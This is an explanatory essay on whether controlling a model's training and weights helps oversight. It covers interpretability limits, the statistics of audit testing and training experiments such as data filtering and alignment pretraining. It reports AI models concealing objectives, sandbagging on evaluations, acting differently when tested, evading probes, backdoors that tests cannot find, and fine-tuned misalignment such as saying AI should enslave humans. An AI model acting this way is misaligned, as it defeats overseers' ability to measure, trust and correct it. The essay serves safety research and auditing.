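# Whether control over a model's development and parameters improves oversight, and how outside audits can verify it

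## What control over a model's development means, and what is claimed for it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. How a model responds to any input depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that an automatic process adjusts during training. A model can have up to about a trillion of them. People design the training process and choose the text used in it, but they don't set the numbers by hand.

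Companies differ in how much of a model's development they control. Many rent access to a model that another firm made. Others download a finished model and adapt it, and a small number choose the data, run every stage of training and keep the parameters. Some of this last group argue that their control lets them understand and steer a model better than a company building on someone else's work can. Other developers with much the same control say they understand their own models poorly. This disagreement matters for oversight because buyers and regulators have to decide how much it should reassure them that a company made its own model.

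### How a developer makes a large model

Developers start with an architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations into which the parameters fit. The parameters are random at first, so the output is gibberish. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error, or loss, is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and about 6.9 when *p* is one in a thousand. The training software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

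Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is the technical report on a model that Microsoft trained from scratch. The model has 962 billion parameters, of which about 35 billion are used for any one token. The company pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. It then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, in a phase it calls mid-training, with more weight on science, mathematics and code. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 170,000 years to read the pretraining data alone. So a developer that "knows" its training data knows the sources and the filters it applied to them, but has not read the text.

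The early stages of training produce a base model, which has wide knowledge but no settled way of acting. Microsoft AI says these stages "do not specify how the model should behave"; post-training does that. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way (one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety) and then combined them.

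During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. Checkpoints let developers resume training after a crash and investigate when a behaviour appeared.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up abilities the other model already has. Microsoft AI grants that this is a faster way to develop a model. It says it used no outside company's model as a teacher, though its recipe does include self-distillation, in which the teacher is the developer's own model. It therefore objects to using a teacher whose development it did not control, not to distillation itself.

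### From sending prompts to full-cycle control

Customers who only send prompts have the least control over a model. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Colin Raffel, 2025) describes them as treating the model as a fixed black box that takes in text and returns text. They can write standing instructions or add relevant documents to the input, and they see the model's answers. The provider keeps the parameters, the training data and the model's internal calculations to itself.

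A company that adapts an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can do much more. It can record the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. It can alter the parameters directly, or run its own post-training and change the model's behaviour substantially. It can also keep a copy that no supplier will update or withdraw. But publishers of open-weight models usually keep the training data to themselves, and often the earlier checkpoints too. If something in the pretraining data caused an odd behaviour, the company can train against the behaviour but cannot look up the cause.

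A developer has full-cycle control if it chose the data, training procedure and tests from the first step to release, and holds the parameters. Developers can choose from many kinds of data. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM, a university centre that studies large models, lists Anthropic's sources as web crawling, its own products, licences, human annotation and model-generated text. Microsoft AI, by contrast, kept model-generated text out of pretraining as far as it could.

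Perhaps the most distinctive power at this level is that the developer can make the model again with something changed. Microsoft AI does this on what it calls a scaling ladder, a family of models of increasing size. From the baseline versions it fits a curve,

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

where *L* is the loss on text held back from training, *C* is the cost of training, and *A*, *α* and *E* are constants that come out of the fit. *E* is the floor that no amount of spending gets below. When an engineer proposes a new data source or design, the team trains versions with the change and calculates an efficiency gain: how much more the baseline would have to cost to reach the same loss. A gain of 1.2 means 20% more. This is real predictive knowledge about a model that does not exist yet, and a company that only has someone else's finished parameters cannot get it from them. It is also knowledge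 of a particular sort. The curve forecasts an average over a vast amount of text, and a good forecast of the average does not tell anyone whether the model will flatter its users or hide a mistake.

Even a company with full-cycle control may use components made elsewhere. MAI-Thinking-1's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, came from OpenAI; Microsoft AI chose it because it fitted its existing tools. An organisation's control over development also doesn't mean that any one person in it understands the whole process. Raffel thinks that semi-isolated teams build many of the leading models, with one group choosing the architecture, another the pretraining data, and another post-training the model it receives. If that is right, a company can control every step without anyone in it being able to explain how the steps interact.

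An outsider can also see how a model was developed without having made any of the choices. Some developers release fully open models, with data, code and checkpoints as well as parameters, which lets outsiders study nearly everything the developers saw.

### The argument for training from scratch

Microsoft stated the case for full-cycle control most directly in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's announcement of the model on 2 June 2026. The company names three principles. Capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because a model that imitates another remains tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations. Data should be clean and traceable. The developer should be self-sufficient, from the chips to the reinforcement learning software, so that it can shape the whole system to its needs.

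The second principle carries the weight for oversight. A developer that cannot account for what shaped a model, Microsoft AI argues, "cannot fully understand its behavior or credibly improve it". There is an obvious sense in which this is right. Suppose a model gives strangely evasive answers on some subject. If it learned from another company's model, the evasiveness might be a policy that the other company trained in on purpose, and the new owner would have no record of the decision. With full records it could at least go and look. (Outsiders dispute Microsoft's account of its own data.)

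Microsoft claims that knowing a model's origins is necessary to understand it fully. It does not follow that this knowledge is sufficient, or even that it provides most of that understanding, and Microsoft did not argue that a company with clean records understands its model.

The word "steerability" needs similar care. The technical report criticises distilled intelligence for lacking what a model needs for "long, enduring climbs", meaning long runs of reinforcement learning in which test scores keep rising. This claim is about improving capabilities, and a developer could be right about it and still be poor at noticing when a model pursues the wrong goal. Control is also a selling point. By August 2026, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, an updated version of the announcement, recommended the model to businesses that need "quality, provenance, control and cost efficiency". None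 of this makes the argument wrong, but using control to sell the model is not evidence for the argument.

Developers of fully open models accept Microsoft's premise about origins but not the part about ownership. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models so that other researchers can trace a behaviour back to the text and training steps behind it. On this view, anyone who has these records can do the tracing, whether or not they own the model.

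In 2025, two Swiss public universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, a national model. Supporters of such models worry about dependence on foreign companies. A state that runs its services on a foreign company's model cannot inspect how the company trained it, or stop the company from changing it or cutting off access. Downloading an open-weight model protects the state against changes and lost access, but only a model with known origins solves the problem of inspection. Here too, the case for controlling pretraining depends on how valuable it is to know how a model was made.

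### The argument that models are grown

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also trains its own models and holds their parameters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a very different lesson in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025 that compares training to growing a plant. A developer picks the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species, the water and light, and a trellis to direct growth. In both cases the detailed structure arises by itself, and knowing the conditions does not explain that structure. Amodei notes that ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to. Nobody wrote the mechanism by which a language model summarises a financial document, so nobody can look up why it produced one word rather than another.

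Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads research on the internal structure of models, made the same point at a Vatican event in May 2026. In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) said that we understand an airplane because we designed every part of it and know the physics that act on it, but that AI models remain in important ways mysterious "even to those of us who train them". In *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, likewise said that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours in AI than in traditional software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it."

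Breeding may be a closer comparison than gardening. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) contrasts technologies that people build, such as cars, with those they shaped from living things. An engineer can explain why each part of a car is there, whereas farmers changed wheat enormously over thousands of years without knowing what a gene was.

These admissions carry weight because they come from people who have the control in question, but those people also have an interest in making them. Amodei's essay is a plea for more interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, and he says openly in it that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from that research. Anthropic has since given investors a related warning in its October 2026 share prospectus. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company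 warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is some evidence that controlling the whole development process does not by itself bring understanding of the model.

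This argument also has limits. Amodei does not think that models must stay opaque, and in 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its main effort from complete explanations to nearer-term safety work. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (James Henry, 2026), a blog post by a writer who is not a full-time researcher, draws a useful distinction between two meanings of "black box". One is that we cannot look inside, which is true for a customer but not for anyone who holds the parameters. The other is that we have not understood what we see there. Henry points out that biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

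The plant comparison is consistent with control adding something. Amodei allows in a footnote that the conditions dictate "roughly where the plant grows". A gardener who knows the seed and the soil can predict more than a passer-by, even if neither can say where the next leaf will come.

Microsoft's view that a developer cannot fully understand a model without knowing its origins is compatible with Amodei's view that knowing them is not enough. The open question is how much better a full-cycle developer can foresee and correct a model's behaviour than a competent team that has only the finished parameters.

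### Influence, understanding and confirmation

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together three abilities that need different evidence.

Influence is the ability to change what a model does. A developer shows it by altering the data, training or parameters and getting the intended change in behavior, ideally without unwanted side effects.

Understanding here covers both prediction and explanation. Prediction means saying in advance how the model will act in an untried situation, and explanation means identifying the data, training step or internal mechanism that produced a behaviour. A team may manage one without the other. Long experience with similar models might let it guess well without knowing the mechanism, and a convincing explanation of one failure may not help it predict the next. Influence over a model is poor evidence of either, since a developer can often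 train a behaviour away without learning where it came from.

Confirmation is the ability of someone outside the company to check the other two. Without it, a developer might control and understand its model well, but the public would have only its word for it. Olah told the Vatican audience that every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and that people outside those incentives have to pay close attention. VandeHei and Allen observe that in the United States, companies at present largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

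An outsider also has to check both the model and the developer's account of how it made the model. An auditor can test the model directly, given enough access. The account consists of the developer's claims about which data went in, what the filters took out, and whether another company's model served as a teacher. Microsoft's case for full-cycle control relies heavily on such claims about the past, which are hard to check for an auditor who can only put questions to the finished model.

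## What theory says about knowing a model from its parameters or its tests

A developer that holds a model's parameters has, in one sense, a complete description of it. Anyone with the parameters, the architecture and enough computing power can calculate the probability that the model gives to each possible next token, for any input. An auditor who can only put questions to the model has no such description. But a developer that can calculate each answer may still not know in advance what kind of answers the model will give, or why, and there are mathematical reasons to expect this gap.

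### What a trillion parameters tell their owner

No single parameter has a meaning alone, and this is a bigger problem for anyone trying to read a model than the number of parameters. A person reading one parameter a second, without sleep, would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion of them, but computers read much faster.

A parameter is usually a multiplier. In a simple network, each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a parameter, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it isn't. A multiplier of 0.37 could make the model more or less honest, depending on what the incoming number stands for, the other products in the sum, and what later units do with the result. Even the multiplier's size is partly arbitrary. If an engineer doubles every parameter leading into such a unit, the unit's output doubles. Halving every parameter leading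 out then cancels the change, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before.

So researchers look for structure at a higher level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that many behaviours arise from interactions among components across several layers. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that can reproduce a behaviour, such as recalling a fact, by itself. If an analyst could reduce a trillion parameters to a circuit of a few dozen parts, a person might be able to follow it.

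### Several explanations for one network

A tiny network with two hidden units takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| Inputs | First unit (is at least one input 1?) | Second unit (are both inputs 1?) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst could explain the last step as a veto, in which the output copies the first unit unless the second blocks it, or as a comparison, in which the output is 1 when the two units differ. Both explanations give the correct output for every possible input. They are still incompatible, because they would give different outputs if the first unit were 0 and the second were 1, a state that no input produces.

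An analyst who holds the parameters can force the units into that state and see which explanation still holds. An outsider who sees only answers can't do this, but the test doesn't always identify a single explanation. Suppose a network contains two copies of a calculation, either of which is enough to produce the right output. If the analyst deletes one copy, the behaviour remains, so whichever copy is left looks like the mechanism.

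This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied whether more than one explanation can pass the field's own tests. They trained networks on toy logical tasks and kept them small enough for a computer to list and check every candidate explanation. They tried two approaches, which were to find the part of the network that performs the task and then interpret it, and to start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) summarises their finding that several circuits reproduce the same behaviour and one circuit admits several interpretations. Because Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate, the result doesn't rest on any unproved assumption.

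Toy networks might be a poor guide to large ones, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines the same question in pretrained language models from three families. It gave the models questions in ordinary language, took the group of neurons that a demonstration would present as responsible for the answer, and tested every subset of that group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is fairly encouraging, although an investigator may well be most interested in the cases where the model was unsure.

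Circuits also vary with the examples an analyst uses to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes a method with stability guarantees, notes that swapping in examples with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, kept each one defensible, and traced the effect through to the statement that a company would file with a regulator. The evidence in the statement changed with those choices. A functional test showed that the circuits were not interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Two honest auditors could therefore have the same parameters, use accepted methods, and file different accounts of why the model did something.

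How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behavior and lets people change it. That seems right for someone repairing a known fault. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to rely on the explanation in an untested situation, because two explanations can agree on every input tried so far and disagree on the next.

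### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

An analyst who doesn't need the circuit to be unique may just want the smallest one that performs the task. A network with 100 units has about 10^30 possible subsets, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. But a huge number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard by itself. Navigation software quickly finds the shortest of astronomically many routes across a continent because its method avoids trying them all. The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit therefore depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

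In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem have no efficient algorithm, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that is also part of most language models. In one version, the analyst has a network, an input and a number *k*, and must find a circuit of at most *k* parts that produces the same output as the whole network on that input.

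This problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. If P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, then no method finds these circuits quickly in every network. Nobody has proved or refuted that assumption.

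A natural reply is that useful circuits will be small, so the analyst only needs to search among small ones. But a network of a million units contains about 3 × 10^53 different groups of ten. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of their problems stay hard even when features of the model or the circuit, such as the circuit's size, are small. These proofs need a stronger assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, states it in terms of searching *n* points for *k* that are all linked to one another. Trying every group takes roughly *n^k* steps. The assumption is that no method takes only

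$$F(k)\,n^{c}$$

steps, where *F* is any computable function and the exponent *c* stays the same however large *k* becomes. In plain terms, looking for a bigger group has to get disproportionately more expensive as the number of points grows.

Until October 2026, researchers could support this assumption with a still stronger one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether some setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of short conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps, and ETH held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic then published algorithms that refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, these replace the *n* in the exponent with

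$$\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

up to a constant factor, which grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

This does not overturn the circuit results, because Adolfi and colleagues never relied on ETH. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which in turn implies P ≠ NP. A weaker assumption may still be true when a stronger one that implies it is false, which is why Molter continues to use FPT ≠ W[1]. But there is now one less reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], the premise of the results about small circuits. The NP-hardness results depend only on P ≠ NP, which is a safer assumption.

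Having a network's parameters doesn't make it easy to rule out bad behaviour either. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), deciding whether any input can push a network's output into a given range is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also in NP. Again, this rules out an efficient algorithm for all cases only if P ≠ NP. The result matters for audits because anyone who finds a bad input can give it to others to check by running the network, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, for networks in general, that no bad input exists.

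These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, and their proofs use networks designed to encode hard puzzles. A network trained on ordinary text might be far easier to analyse. Delivery companies plan good routes every day even though finding the best route is NP-hard, and interpretability researchers likewise use shortcuts that often find something useful without any guarantee. How an algorithm's running time grows can also have little to do with practice. For example, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm refuting ETH tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

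An analyst can also accept a circuit that may not be the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues showed that some "quasi-minimal" circuits, which produce the behaviour and contain at least one necessary part, are quick to find. The analyst removes parts one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then puts the last part back. The resulting circuit works and needs that part, but its other parts may be unnecessary. Suppose two units cancel each other, one adding 5 to the output and the other subtracting 5. Removing either changes the output, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps both, even though removing the pair would change nothing.

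These limits apply equally to everyone who has the parameters, whether they trained the model from scratch or downloaded it. If full-cycle control helps here, it probably does so earlier, by letting the developer choose an architecture or training procedure that makes the finished network easier to analyse. Worst-case theorems don't rule this out.

### What clean tests can establish

An auditor might ignore the internals and just test the model many times. Suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the auditor runs *n* independent tests that have the same mix of situations as real use. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they do all pass, the auditor can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By the usual convention, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%:

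$$(1-p)^n < 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) < −3.0, to one decimal place. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* tests with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%. A failure rate at that limit would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the limit down to one failure per billion uses, the auditor would need three billion clean tests.

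The true rate may be well below the limit, or even zero. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were above the limit, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance the model is safe. Whether 300,000 failures would be tolerable depends on how much harm each could do, which is far greater for working weapon instructions than for a wrong date in a history answer.

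The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the grading method catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and it may catch fewer than half when the failure is something like a skilful lie. The tests must also be independent. If an auditor writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, but the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 10,000 tests count as only 100 and the limit is about 3%.

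The most serious difficulty is that the tests may differ from real use. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in short conversations but fails half the time in very long ones, which make up 1% of its use. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, or five million failures in a billion uses. An auditor who tests only short conversations will find no failures, however many tests they run, and the formula will give a limit that is correct for short conversations but far too low for the model's overall use.

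Real use can differ from the tests. Attackers search for inputs that make the model fail rather than picking inputs at random. A company may connect the model to new tools after the audit. The model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and act differently. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what developers have to assume when they argue from tests that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They must assume that the testers thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that any model capable of the real harm would pass the practice tasks, and that the tests drew out the model's full ability. The last assumption is false if the model underperforms on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can study what people might try, but see no clear way to justify them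 for a model acting on its own. They want regulators to make developers state the assumptions and defend them to outside experts.

A company that runs a popular service can narrow the gap by drawing its tests from real conversations, if its privacy rules allow this. This gives it an advantage over most outside auditors, but the advantage comes from operating the service, so a company that serves a downloaded model to the public has it too.

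Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions in their field, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no efficient test will find. To guard against such behaviours, a company has to rely on what it knows about who trained its model and how. If the company trains the model itself, it no longer has to worry about a dishonest supplier, but an outside auditor then has the same worry about the company.

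## Experiments on steering a model through its training

The best available evidence on whether a developer's choices influence a model comes from training the model twice with one change between runs, because the two versions share almost everything else. These experiments are weaker evidence that the developer understands the model, since the developer may learn what a change does only by making it.

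### Leaving a subject out of the data

Developers usually stop a model from helping with weapons by training it to refuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo that with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would stay ignorant of it even when someone tried to teach it.

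Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team filtered out biology that might be useful for weapons. A language model compiled a list of characteristic terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software then searched the training data for texts containing at least two of those terms, and a small classifier decided which of those to remove. More than 90% of the texts had too few of the terms to need the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search found, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

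The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that tend to go along with dangerous ones. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

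Then the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). Protections added after pretraining failed in less than a tenth as many steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it quickly failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. That is worrying because a company could remove the protection by accident.

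Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when given a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence held when fine-tuning was combined with supplied text.

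Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise fact comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove its source, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help criminals needs no special knowledge. A later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), finds the same pattern and adds that filtering a whole field of science gives lasting protection, but filtering a niche topic does not.

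*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested how filtering scales by removing individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered one to predict text on the unwanted subject equally well, and this factor had grown with model size. The trend is encouraging, and a developer can extrapolate it before paying for a big training run. But 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards. Larger models also learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters, which the review lists as an open question.

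### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried a narrower removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as MAI-Thinking-1. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had intended this. The company traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before publishing the parameters, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

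*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The new training added about 57 points without the cuts and about 48 with them, so the cuts undid roughly a sixth of the gain.

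The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has since tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of them it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model finished the hardest network. The removal is a modest safeguard, because it left an open-weight model that can perform at this level.

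Moonshot's cuts achieved much less than the biology filter partly because they left Kimi K3's pretraining alone, so the new model kept whatever security knowledge its base already had. Probably more important, writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as repairing a program, so a company that wants a model to program very well can't filter out most of what hacking requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the abilities that emerge. Kimi is a practical example, since Moonshot could measure the effect of its cuts afterwards, but there is no sign that it could have calculated the 9.5 points beforehand.

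### Adding texts about well-behaved AI

The internet has many stories and warnings about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict such text might behave like those machines when someone addresses it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

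The team then put the models in 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like about two thirds of these. The team kept the rest out of the documents to test whether the effect would carry over to them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

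| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% in the top row is weak evidence that web text makes models behave badly. The 9% and 6% are much stronger evidence of a real effect. They also suggest that adding good examples helps more than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model that has read nothing about such situations hasn't learned how an AI should act in them.

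The effect lasted through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on the good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Other results were odd. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, and the model with the good examples did slightly worse than it had before post-training. Tice and colleagues offer possible reasons for both results but say they lack clear explanations. They could influence the outcome but not predict it in detail. They also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. Their test had models choose between two written options, which is very different from an AI system working with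 real tools.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A filter makes the model ignorant for everybody, including the vaccine researcher. An alternative is to let the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Ordinary training bases each adjustment on the parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. *Gradient Routing* (2024) adds a mask that depends on the text. Applied directly to the parameters, the rule is

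$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, g_i(x)$$

where *θᵢ* is a parameter, *η* is the size of the step, *gᵢ(x)* is the gradient on text *x*, and *mᵢ(x)* is the mask. When *x* is about, say, virology, the mask is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 everywhere else, so only that region learns from it. The developer can later remove the region for the public and keep it for vetted users.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improved the method and tested it on small models. The tests removed one of two languages from one model and biology from another trained on Wikipedia. The method removed the target knowledge with less damage to everything else than data filtering did, and it also handled labelling mistakes better. When some of the target text was unlabelled, little of what the model learned from it ended up outside the removable region. The method requires extra computing, and nobody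 has publicly shown that it works on a model as large as those companies sell.

The methods described so far assume that the developer applies them from the first training step. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology knowledge within models that had already learned it. The models were mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the method added new experts to hold the knowledge. With masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP-Bio after the researchers deleted the new experts, because a mask controls where new learning goes but doesn't remove what the old parameters already contain. Extra steps that pushed the old experts to forget and steered the relevant text towards the new ones lowered this to between 30.5 and 36.6 points, and a final cleanup dealt with what remained. A company that has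 only finished parameters can therefore get some of the benefit, with more work.

### Using a model's internals to guide training

Filters and masks require a developer to decide in advance which texts to worry about. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, would rather monitor what a model is learning and choose what to keep. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate talk, so it gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split each training update into labelled parts, and a developer could keep the part that improves maths and discard the part that teaches pirate talk.

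Deleting the part of the model that produces pirate talk doesn't work, because the training data still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire says its methods avoid this problem, though so far they shape only fairly simple behaviours.

A well-known objection to training on this kind of measurement is that the model can learn to evade it. Suppose a developer has a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and detects when the model is making something up. The developer penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer making things up, or by representing its inventions in a form the probe doesn't recognise, and training favours whichever is easier. If the representation changes, the developer is worse off than before, because the model still makes things up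 and the probe no longer detects it.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail this way. In its work on made-up answers, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe examines only the copy. Since the copy never changes, the model can improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own internals. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy represents as true. Goodfire says the approach kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up answers in the trained model itself. The result is promising, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and comes from a company with a product to sell.

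Training a model with interpretability tools is still a concern for audits. Amodei's essay proposed interpretability as an independent test of finished models, but a developer can't use it that way after training on the same test. Goodfire suggests training with tools that take little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones. It concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so several tools might miss the same problem. An auditor would at least want to know which tools the developer had used in training.

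### Narrow training that changed general conduct

The experiments above mostly produced the kind of change developers wanted, but the one in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) produced an unintended change. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model eight selected questions on other topics, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave a bored user dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect also appeared in open-weight models, but it was weaker.

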